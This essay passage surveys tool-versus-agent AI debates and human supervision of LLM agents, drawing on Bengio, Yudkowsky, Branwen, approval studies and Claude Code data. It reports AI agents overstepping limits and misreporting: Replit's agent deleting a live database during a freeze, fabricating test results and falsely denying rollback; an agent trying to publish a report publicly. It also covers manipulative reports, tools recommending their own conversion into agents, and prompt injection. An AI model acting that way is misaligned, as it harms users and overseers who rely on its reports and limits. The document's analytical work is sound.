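Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 would make any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only a 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ share of predictors would make all of them. They expect *C* to be small because training that ignores consequences does not directly favour the dangerous predictors.

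The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the initial assumptions to steer the system towards harm, and that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together create an unacceptable one. The ideal predictor may also miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

The theorem follows from the limits on *R* and *C* by simple algebra, so the case for safety depends on how small those quantities are. Nobody can compute either one in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest that testers search for dangerous predictors within a band. Such a search could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

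The chatbot calculation probably greatly underestimates *R*, because a neural network's mistakes are often related. A predictor that had never learned how flattery can harm a vulnerable person might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not require independent mistakes and that the figure is only illustrative. But their more general argument for a small *R* is a conjecture they have not established for any specific harm.

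### Technical objections

A predictor might contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues' partial solution is to make the system explain its predictions in ordinary-language statements and have the predictor assign a probability to each. A false explanation should then conflict with other statements and increase the training loss. They concede that this can't expose information the system can't put into words. They argue that an agent hidden in the network would still have to make many coordinated errors to do serious harm, so this reply also depends on *R* and *C*.

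Self-fulfilling predictions are another difficulty. If the system published a 5% risk that a bank would fail, customers might stay calm and the risk would be 5%. If it published 90%, they might rush to withdraw their money and make that figure accurate. An honest predictor could give either answer. In the proposed design, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and separate code chooses among the answers that would prove accurate, using a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the least harmful. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these alternatives accurately is an open problem.

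Most human writing consists of claims, and verified facts are rare outside mathematics and formal science. The system might therefore learn what "it is true that" means in physics and misapply it in politics. To prevent this, the system must consider whether each claim recorded in its training data is true, as well as the fact that someone made it. Bengio and colleagues hope that one fact will often be the simplest explanation for what many people say, but treat this as an assumption to test. Widely shared mistakes are a hard case, because a common misconception also explains why many people make the same claim.

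The theory is also far from a working system. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero would have to train the proposed predictor from scratch, with methods that researchers have not yet shown to work at the scale of the leading models. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt existing language models as guardrails, but these could imitate human goals, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

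Even if all of this worked, the predictor could still become part of an agent. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". The 2025 paper describes how a user could do this by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answers, as in Tallinn's master program. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and block questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the safety argument does not cover agents built on the predictor, and that LawZero is now researching such agents.

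### Aguirre's case for a prohibition

If anyone with access to a powerful tool can turn it into an agent, keeping AI as a tool requires rules for people as well as a safe design. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for such rules in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality (the ability to work in many fields) and autonomy. In his view, nobody should build systems with all three until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure.

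Aguirre calls the alternative "Tool AI", but he draws the line differently from Karnofsky. He considers some systems that are autonomous but not general to be among the least problematic. Kasbah's trading agents would fit this description, since they made deals without asking for approval but could do nothing except haggle. Under Karnofsky's definition, they would not be tools because they carried out the actions they selected.

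Aguirre argues that tools can provide almost everything humanity wants from AI, and that giving up AGI would not weaken national security. He is more cautious about safety, calling tools "(probably, in principle) manageable", and he acknowledges that they could concentrate power in a few hands. Karnofsky raised the same concern in 2011, when he imagined a reckless owner asking a tool how to take over the world.

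A prohibition would change the fourth premise, because tools could then prevail even if people didn't prefer them. Governments would have to enforce the rule even against companies and other governments that expected to gain from breaking it. They would also have to decide how much autonomy to allow a system that is already capable in many fields. An owner can make an LLM agent more autonomous without changing the underlying model, by giving the agent another account or removing an approval step.

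## The case that tools are not safe or will not stay tools

Critics of tool AI have made two arguments. In 2012, Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that a very capable tool could do serious harm even if it only wrote reports. Gwern Branwen later argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people would give up tools because agents would work better. Either argument could be right without the other, because a tool might be safe but too slow to compete, or dangerous but still sell well.

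### Four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky began with the short program that Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn, which scores the predicted outcome of every possible action and reports the best one. He called four parts of it "magical", meaning only that nobody had explained how they would work. These parts have to understand what the user wants, predict what each action would lead to, search for a good plan, and explain the plan to the user.

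Karnofsky assumed the program would understand a request about as well as a person does. This now looks like the easiest of the four, since language models interpret ordinary requests well, though they still have to guess what the user leaves out.

Karnofsky pictured a tool that makes predictions by running a human-quality method on much better hardware. Yudkowsky responded with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Ordinary human planning can't find such solutions, so they had to study the structure of the puzzle and write a new kind of program. A tool that beat people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code.

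The search is also harder than it looks in the sketch, because no computer can try every possible action. Even a route planner does not check every route. It might explore the most promising roads first and accept any route at most 20% longer than the best one. Several routes may qualify, and which one appears depends on how the search works. For a request such as "cure this disease", there is no guarantee that the plan is close to the best one, so it will depend on which plans the program can easily generate as well as on what the user wants.

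Software may need to plan how it carries out a sophisticated search. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Branwen quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined software whose plan for searching begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it. The software would do this harm before it had reported anything for a person to approve. But it would need some way to affect the outside world, which a program confined to calculation might not have.

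### Informing and influencing

A plan has far more consequences than anyone could read about, so the tool has to choose which to explain. Yudkowsky thought that a phrase like "describe the consequences to the user" made this sound easier than it is. A tool following that instruction would be choosing its words for their effect on a person. It would do something like predict what the user would believe after reading each possible explanation, compare those beliefs with reality, and show the explanation that brings them closest.

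Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader in which someone asks a tool how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The tool answers that the person will die soon whatever they do, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The person despairs and commits suicide. This reaction to the report makes the prediction come true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Rewarding a different effect creates different problems. If the tool chooses the report that leads to the best outcome, it will choose a false report whenever that produces a better outcome than a true one. If it chooses the report that makes the user happiest, it may choose one that persuades the user to take drugs.

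Influence does not require a lie. Suppose a tool gives a patient's future health a score of 0.8 with an operation and 0.5 without it. It can report that 90 patients in 100 recover, or that 10 in 100 do not. In this invented case, 90% of readers would agree to the operation after the first report, but only 40% after the second. The expected scores are:

first report: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

second report: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62

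A tool that chooses reports by their results will show a patient the report most likely to produce the decision the tool scores highest. The patient still makes the final decision, but is less likely to notice if the scores are wrong, because the tool chose the report for its power to persuade.

One commenter replied that the illness example describes an agent. A tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it, so it would not select the wording for its effects. This is close to Karnofsky's own description, and it works when a simple, fixed rule can produce the report, as when software draws a route on a map. Another commenter doubted that it would work for complicated plans, because summarising them would take a great deal of intelligence and the user would not see the other summaries the tool could have written.

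YouTube is a mild real example. According to Branwen, it replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher said in a 2019 talk that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state", and called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The software still only displayed suggestions and viewers still chose what to watch, but this did not stop the company from training the system to change what they did.

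### Google Maps as a test case

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had missed the point. One said that Google Maps finds a route without modelling the user, and that Yudkowsky needed to show how its route-finding could pose a threat. This reader thought Karnofsky had asked the institute to investigate a wide range of possible tools, and Yudkowsky had dismissed them all because a few would be dangerous. Others answered that the dispute was about AGI, which Google Maps is not, and asked how anyone could know that only a few tools would be dangerous.

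Branwen questions whether even Google Maps is clearly a tool. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and their phones send data about the new traffic back to Google. Branwen also assumes that Google constantly tests different versions to see which people use most. The essay therefore suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent" with a hidden reward, such as more visits or advertising revenue. Google Maps can also do harm without deceiving anyone. When all drivers take their own fastest route, an extra road can make everyone's journey longer (Braess's paradox).

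If there is an agent here, it is the route planner together with the company that keeps adjusting it. The planner alone still fits Karnofsky's description. Bengio's rule of consequence invariance would forbid developers from tuning a predictor this way, so the example is more a warning about how companies improve tools than proof that every tool has a hidden goal.

### Plans that nobody can check

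An honest report may still be useless to the person who has to approve it. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If it recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Similarly, a tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted.

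People can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning behind it. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, for example. Such a check doesn't help when the first real test of a plan is to carry it out. The user could ask for plans that people can understand, but the tool would then have to predict what its readers find convincing, which brings back the problem of influence.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that this is already manageable with ordinary software. Google Maps does not think as he does, and he couldn't make sense of its internal workings, but its interface lets him understand its recommendations. Yudkowsky pointed to the system that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its predictions would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways to inspect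 it and had used them to improve it. Neither offered evidence about what the builders could see.

Karnofsky later moved towards Yudkowsky's view. His blog post *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) drew on a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped lead. In the longer document, he wrote that deep learning and reinforcement learning seemed to make the transparency he had expected "extremely hard" to achieve.

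Yudkowsky said that tool AI might be the right choice, but that building a safe tool would take almost the same skills as building a safe agent. He also admitted that he had made little progress in working out exactly what a person's approval adds. One reader objected that much of his reply explained only why the institute had not discussed tools before, and that this was no reason to avoid studying them now.

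### Software that never asks

In the full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky had argued that people should expect AGI to be a tool, because practically all existing software could run as one and usually did. Yudkowsky thought this overlooked the software people never see. Computers reallocate memory, cars change the fuel mix and correct skids, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without a person approving each action. He said programmers usually leave people out because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

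Shneiderman had used similar examples in 1997, including the car engine, and wrote that a good interface should mask this kind of complexity. He took the examples to show that automation can leave people in control, while Yudkowsky took them to show that software normally acts without asking.

We can learn little from memory and fuel about software that chooses the result for its user. Trading programs are a closer comparison, because nobody can predict each order. A commenter who worked in high-frequency trading called these programs some of the most autonomous AI in use, but said they were very constrained in the actions they could take. Kasbah's price limits protected its users through much the same kind of constraint.

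### The cost of waiting for approval

Branwen argues in an essay that people will choose agents even if tools are safe. The essay misdates Karnofsky's critique to May 2013. Karnofsky published it on May 11, 2012, before Yudkowsky's reply.

The first part of Branwen's case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a job becomes when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a machine takes 60 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 5 minutes to approve it. A better machine then cuts its own share to one minute:

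| | Slow machine | Fast machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine's work** | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
| **Approval** | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Total** | 65 minutes | 6 minutes |
| **Approval's share of the total** | About 8% | About 83% |

The machine is 60 times faster, but the whole job is only about 11 times faster because approval still takes five minutes. Even a machine that took no time could make the job only 13 times faster. Dropping approval would cut the job from 65 minutes to 60 with the slow machine, and from six minutes to one with the fast machine. The fast machine could also prepare 480 pieces of work in an eight-hour day, and approving them all would take five people working full time.

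Checking work takes time, but it can also prevent harm from mistakes. Suppose one piece of work in a hundred contains a mistake that takes ten hours to fix. That averages 6 minutes per piece, so a five-minute check is worthwhile if it catches every mistake. If it catches only half, it saves an average of 3 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The case for approval therefore depends on how good people are at checking and how bad the mistakes are. Companies can also require approval only for risky steps, as Magentic-UI does.

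Branwen uses chess to show how a person's contribution can shrink. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mainly help to prepare the opening moves.

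But in chess the person and the computer both want to win, so the person has no private preference to add. In the Morae study, by contrast, only the shopper knew which flavour of sparkling water to buy. A system that plans better may need no human help with how to do a task and still need to ask what the person wants.

Branwen also thinks advice is often only a substitute for what people want. They would rather be driven somewhere than get excellent directions. Branwen accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

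### Learning by choosing actions

Branwen's second argument is that being able to choose actions makes a system more intelligent. Actions, in this broad sense, include a neural network's choices about which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a problem, or which example to learn from next. For example, a network that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from another cat than from another dog.

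The gain can be large. Suppose engineers want to know the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If they test temperatures at random, they need about a thousand tests to find it to within a degree. If they start at 500 and halve the remaining range after each result, they need only ten. In general, for an acceptable error ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Branwen cites a result of this form for a toy problem, but real data are rarely this simple.

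Acting also produces experience that no existing dataset contains. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Programs trained only on human games can respond badly to very poor moves, because good players avoid them and the data contain few examples. Branwen concludes that a tool might be safe in that it takes no actions, but still be unsafe because it fails as soon as something unusual happens.

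These examples do not all support giving AI more power over the world. As one commenter objected, a system that picks its own training examples is very far from fully autonomous. People could keep control of the glue experiment by having a tool propose each of the ten tests for their approval, which at five minutes per test would take less than an hour. Nobody could approve every move AlphaGo made against itself, but those moves were only on a simulated board. The argument is strongest where learning requires a great many actions in the real world, as when a robot learns to grip unfamiliar objects.

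### Are agents supersets of tools?

Branwen offers a short proof that agents can never do worse. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to communicate and take no other action. It also has further options, so

best result available to the agent ≥ best result available to the tool

The essay makes its claim on the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting and looks far enough ahead for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. The inequality also allows a tie, and Branwen accepts that someone could believe the agent and the tool are equally intelligent.

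The proof also assumes that the agent measures results correctly. The softbot that Weld and Etzioni described had to free up disk space. As a tool, it could have recommended deleting the user's documents, and the user would have refused. As an agent, it had the extra option of deleting them itself, which achieved its goal but left the user worse off. The proof holds for whatever score the agent maximises, but it holds for the user only if that score includes everything the user cares about and the agent finds the best option.

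The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but buyers have to choose among the ones that exist. It also doesn't cover safety. An agent that could do harm but chooses only to give advice may produce the same report as a tool, but its user depends on it to keep making that choice.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a tool might recommend that its user turn it into an agent. A good plan makes the best use of the user's resources, which include the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to make the tool an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

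This need not be explicit in the plan. Copying the tool's software into another system might be one step among hundreds, or the plan might have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. The tool would not need any wish to be free, since it would only be ranking plans as its user had asked.

A commenter answered that a tool could be instructed to complete a limited task and stop. Armstrong replied that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still create an agent. The commenter pointed out that if someone asks Google Maps for the route to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't give them the route to Timbuktu. But planning a route is a narrow task, and Google Maps can't recommend changes to its own software.

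Armstrong acknowledged that he could show the result only for a simple invented case, and that finding out how far it applied to real systems would take much longer. The user can also reject the plan, so the danger depends on whether the user recognises what it would create. Many users would need no persuading to turn the tool into an agent, because an agent would be faster.

### How much of the work is prediction?

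By 2016, Karnofsky also thought that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had come to doubt the importance of the distinction between tools and agents because AI researchers who criticised Bostrom's book did not use it. In the Open Philanthropy document, he wrote that the tool approach still had potential, though he saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

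"Aren't AIs just tools?", a supplement to Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines the technical and economic arguments. It argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies are building agents because users want them.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disagreed with Branwen about where intelligence comes from. He thought training a large model to predict fixed data was the most efficient known way to turn computing power into intelligence. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, he said 99.9% of the computing went into training it to predict text, which produced an "intelligence forklift", and a light "adapter" then made it a useful chatbot. He expected agents to have their uses, but thought large predictors that took no actions would supply most of the intelligence.

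Barak's example is a good reply to the claim that a system must act in the world to become intelligent. Developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, so his figure does not describe the newest models. He did not dispute the economic argument, and said he was not claiming that tools alone could bring the same benefits as agents. If most of a system's intelligence comes from prediction, a developer who already has a strong predictor may need to add relatively little to make it an agent.

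## Can people supervise what they delegate?

When Shneiderman and Maes debated in 1997 whether people could stay in control of software that acted for them, neither had many users to observe. Researchers can now watch people delegate real work to LLM agents, and companies have records of how often users approve, interrupt and override those agents. The best account of why supervision is difficult predates their debate and comes from work on automation in factories and cockpits.

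### Bainbridge on watching automatic systems

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered workplaces where a computer ran a process and a person watched it. Designers often automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually noticing that something is wrong and taking over.

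Automation makes both jobs harder. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. Someone who has only watched for months may perform like the beginner, yet has to take over when a fault makes the job harder than usual. The watcher also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

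Watching is itself hard. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

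Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking people to check decisions that a computer makes better than they do. The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has "an impossible task". Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue's pawn move illustrates the same difficulty.

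Unlike an aircraft in flight, an LLM agent can usually stop and wait while its user reads, so its supervisor has less need for quick manual reactions but just as much need for attention and understanding. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise automatic plants had once run them by hand, and relied on skills that later generations would not have. Programmers who learned to program before coding agents existed are now in a similar position.

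### The work of delegating

In *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis pointed out that a user who delegates a task still has to specify it, communicate with the agent while it works and check the result. If this takes more effort than doing the task, delegation isn't worthwhile, however capable the agent is.

The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* ran into all three problems. The researchers watched 31 people, none of whom had used an agent before, use Operator or Manus, a similar general-purpose agent. Each person spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks from a set of three: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers picked easy tasks, and participants generally managed them. Average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent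 and the task.

People had trouble specifying the job. Some typed only the first step, meaning to continue from there, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote long instructions because they believed the first message had to be perfect. One participant explained that some things are obvious to a person but not to the AI, so "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

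Communication was also a problem. When Operator asked people to take over its browser to sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. Others struggled to find the important events in long, uniform activity logs.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that anything had failed. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Newer agents fail less often, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that people will get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. Nobody did the same tasks by hand for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether delegating saved effort.

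### Finding mistakes in finished work

People often want to leave an agent running and check its work later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of how well people do this with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that shows users its plan for approval.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company used an agent to run three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got the result wrong in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to a shopping basket, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right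 answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct:

| Summary | Accuracy when the agent's answer was wrong |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Written answer linked to evidence | 52% |
| List of requirements met and assumptions made | 65% |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the differences in their results are only suggestive. The participants' reasons are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The flowchart, which showed that process most prominently, had the worst results.

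For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around requirements and assumptions. People found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster with it but were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The sample was small, but the result suggests that how quickly people finish and how sure they feel are poor measures of an oversight tool.

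In the interfaces Shneiderman favored, users looked directly at the thing they were changing, such as a file in a folder, whereas someone checking an agent often looks at an account of what it did. In early research for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one its screenshots showed. Participants also tended to overlook where a problem had begun. The agent kept working after its first mistake, so they expected it to correct itself.

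### Approving actions one at a time

Approving an agent's individual actions is simpler than judging its finished work. The largest test of such approvals comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

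Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, while the testers stopped 143. Only six of those 143 had got past the classifier, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier stopped alone.

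Anthropic benefits when its agent can work without interruption. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, and developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison also favors auto mode, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users had chosen their own settings.

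Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of these, the prompt had been uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt shows only the script's name, not its code.

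*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tried to reduce the burden of supervision by letting people set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second decided only on the actions that a model flagged. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

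| | Approve everything | Model flags actions | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Unrequested actions blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| **Unrequested actions approved when prompted** | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but the people in that group approved nearly half of them. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, and no real money was at stake. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between the rules group and the group with the model was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

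All three groups reported a high degree of control. Shneiderman had wanted interfaces to preserve users' sense of control, but in this experiment that sense was a poor indicator of how much users stopped.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of the permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones, because they may reject a plan after changing their minds about the approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about a plan. Devin, a coding agent, has a second checkpoint where a person reviews the finished changes. With both checkpoints, people judge the purpose and the result, which is close to the only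 kind of monitoring Bainbridge thought possible.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people get used to Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

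Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something needs correcting. This would support Maes, who expected people to hand over more as they learned how an agent behaved.

A less flattering explanation for part of the increase is that users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were steering the work, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions they missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

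The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applies here, few people will watch attentively for that long.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, so people tend to oversee less of the work on the tasks that are hardest to check. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see any later review in customers' own systems.

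### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a freeze on changes. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

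According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also produced fake data, fabricated test results, and wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be rolled back. Vanlightly recounts in a blog post that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

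Shneiderman's conditions each failed in a different way. He wanted the objects of interest to stay in view, and Lemkin had asked the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (quoted from the agent's messages in SFist, 2025), but it did not. Shneiderman wanted small steps, but the agent wiped the entire database. He wanted users to see the effect of each action immediately, but Lemkin relied on the agent's own reports, some of which were false. The deletion was reversible, but for a time this did not help Lemkin because he believed the agent when it said otherwise.

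The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. The agent could still access the live data, and no other software stopped it. Yan mentions a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

Replit's agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked". A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is accurate, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced two measures that don't rely on the agent following instructions. The company would separate development databases from live ones and improve the rollback.

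### Undo and its limits

Programmers already have good equivalents of Shneiderman's undo. Version control keeps a history of every saved change to a project, so programmers can restore an earlier state. A "diff" shows which lines an agent has added or removed, and the programmer can inspect them before accepting the work. An isolated workspace, or sandbox, lets the agent experiment where it can't damage anything else. Hannah Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, traces stop buttons and version control to Rolf Molich and Jakob Nielsen's 1990 principle that software should have "clearly marked exits".

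These devices make supervision easier because the user no longer has to predict every action, only recognise a bad result and return to a good one. But they work best when the agent needs little contact with the outside world, and a completely isolated agent could not book a dentist appointment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability.

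Yang and colleagues designed TaskVM, their system for protecting conditions during a task, with this limit in mind. Before a rollback, it previews which steps it would restore and flags effects that it can't reverse automatically. It can't roll back other companies' applications. If an agent has moved a meeting and announced the new date, the user can restore the calendar entry, but colleagues may already have read the announcement.

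A mistaken payment may be refundable, perhaps for a fee and with the seller's agreement. A mistaken message can be corrected, though some recipients may never see the correction. Disclosing a secret is worse, because nobody can make people forget it or be sure of finding every copy. One of Anthropic's agents, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

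That agent was still trying to deliver the report, and uploading a file is an ordinary action, but the destination made this upload dangerous. A permission system that simply labels uploads as safe or unsafe would miss this danger, and one that considers each action separately would miss harm that comes from a sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that an approval prompt should restate what the user intended, identify the exact action and explain its combined effect with earlier steps. The user should also be able to check the prompt's claims.

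In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, which supports Maes's view that most delegated work can tolerate mistakes. But 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of a million, and a single one could do more harm than all the reversible mistakes together. A person could give these actions special attention only if software first identified them correctly.

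Refusing an action may not prevent the outcome either. *Let the Agent Do It?* asks what "deny" means when an agent is designed to look for another route. A person who rejects one way of sending a file may not have stopped the agent from sending it another way.

### Text that redirects an agent

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent tries to do what its user wants, even if it does so badly. But in *Agents of Alienation* (1995), Lanier predicted that once people got their information through agents, advertisers would learn to manipulate the agents.

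LLM agents can be manipulated more directly. A model receives its instructions and the pages it reads as one continuous text, and training teaches it to tell them apart but doesn't guarantee that it will. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a web page, email or document, and the model mistakes that text for one of its instructions. The agent may then use its authority for the attacker while its user believes it is still working on the original task.

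In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested how often this happens. It tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

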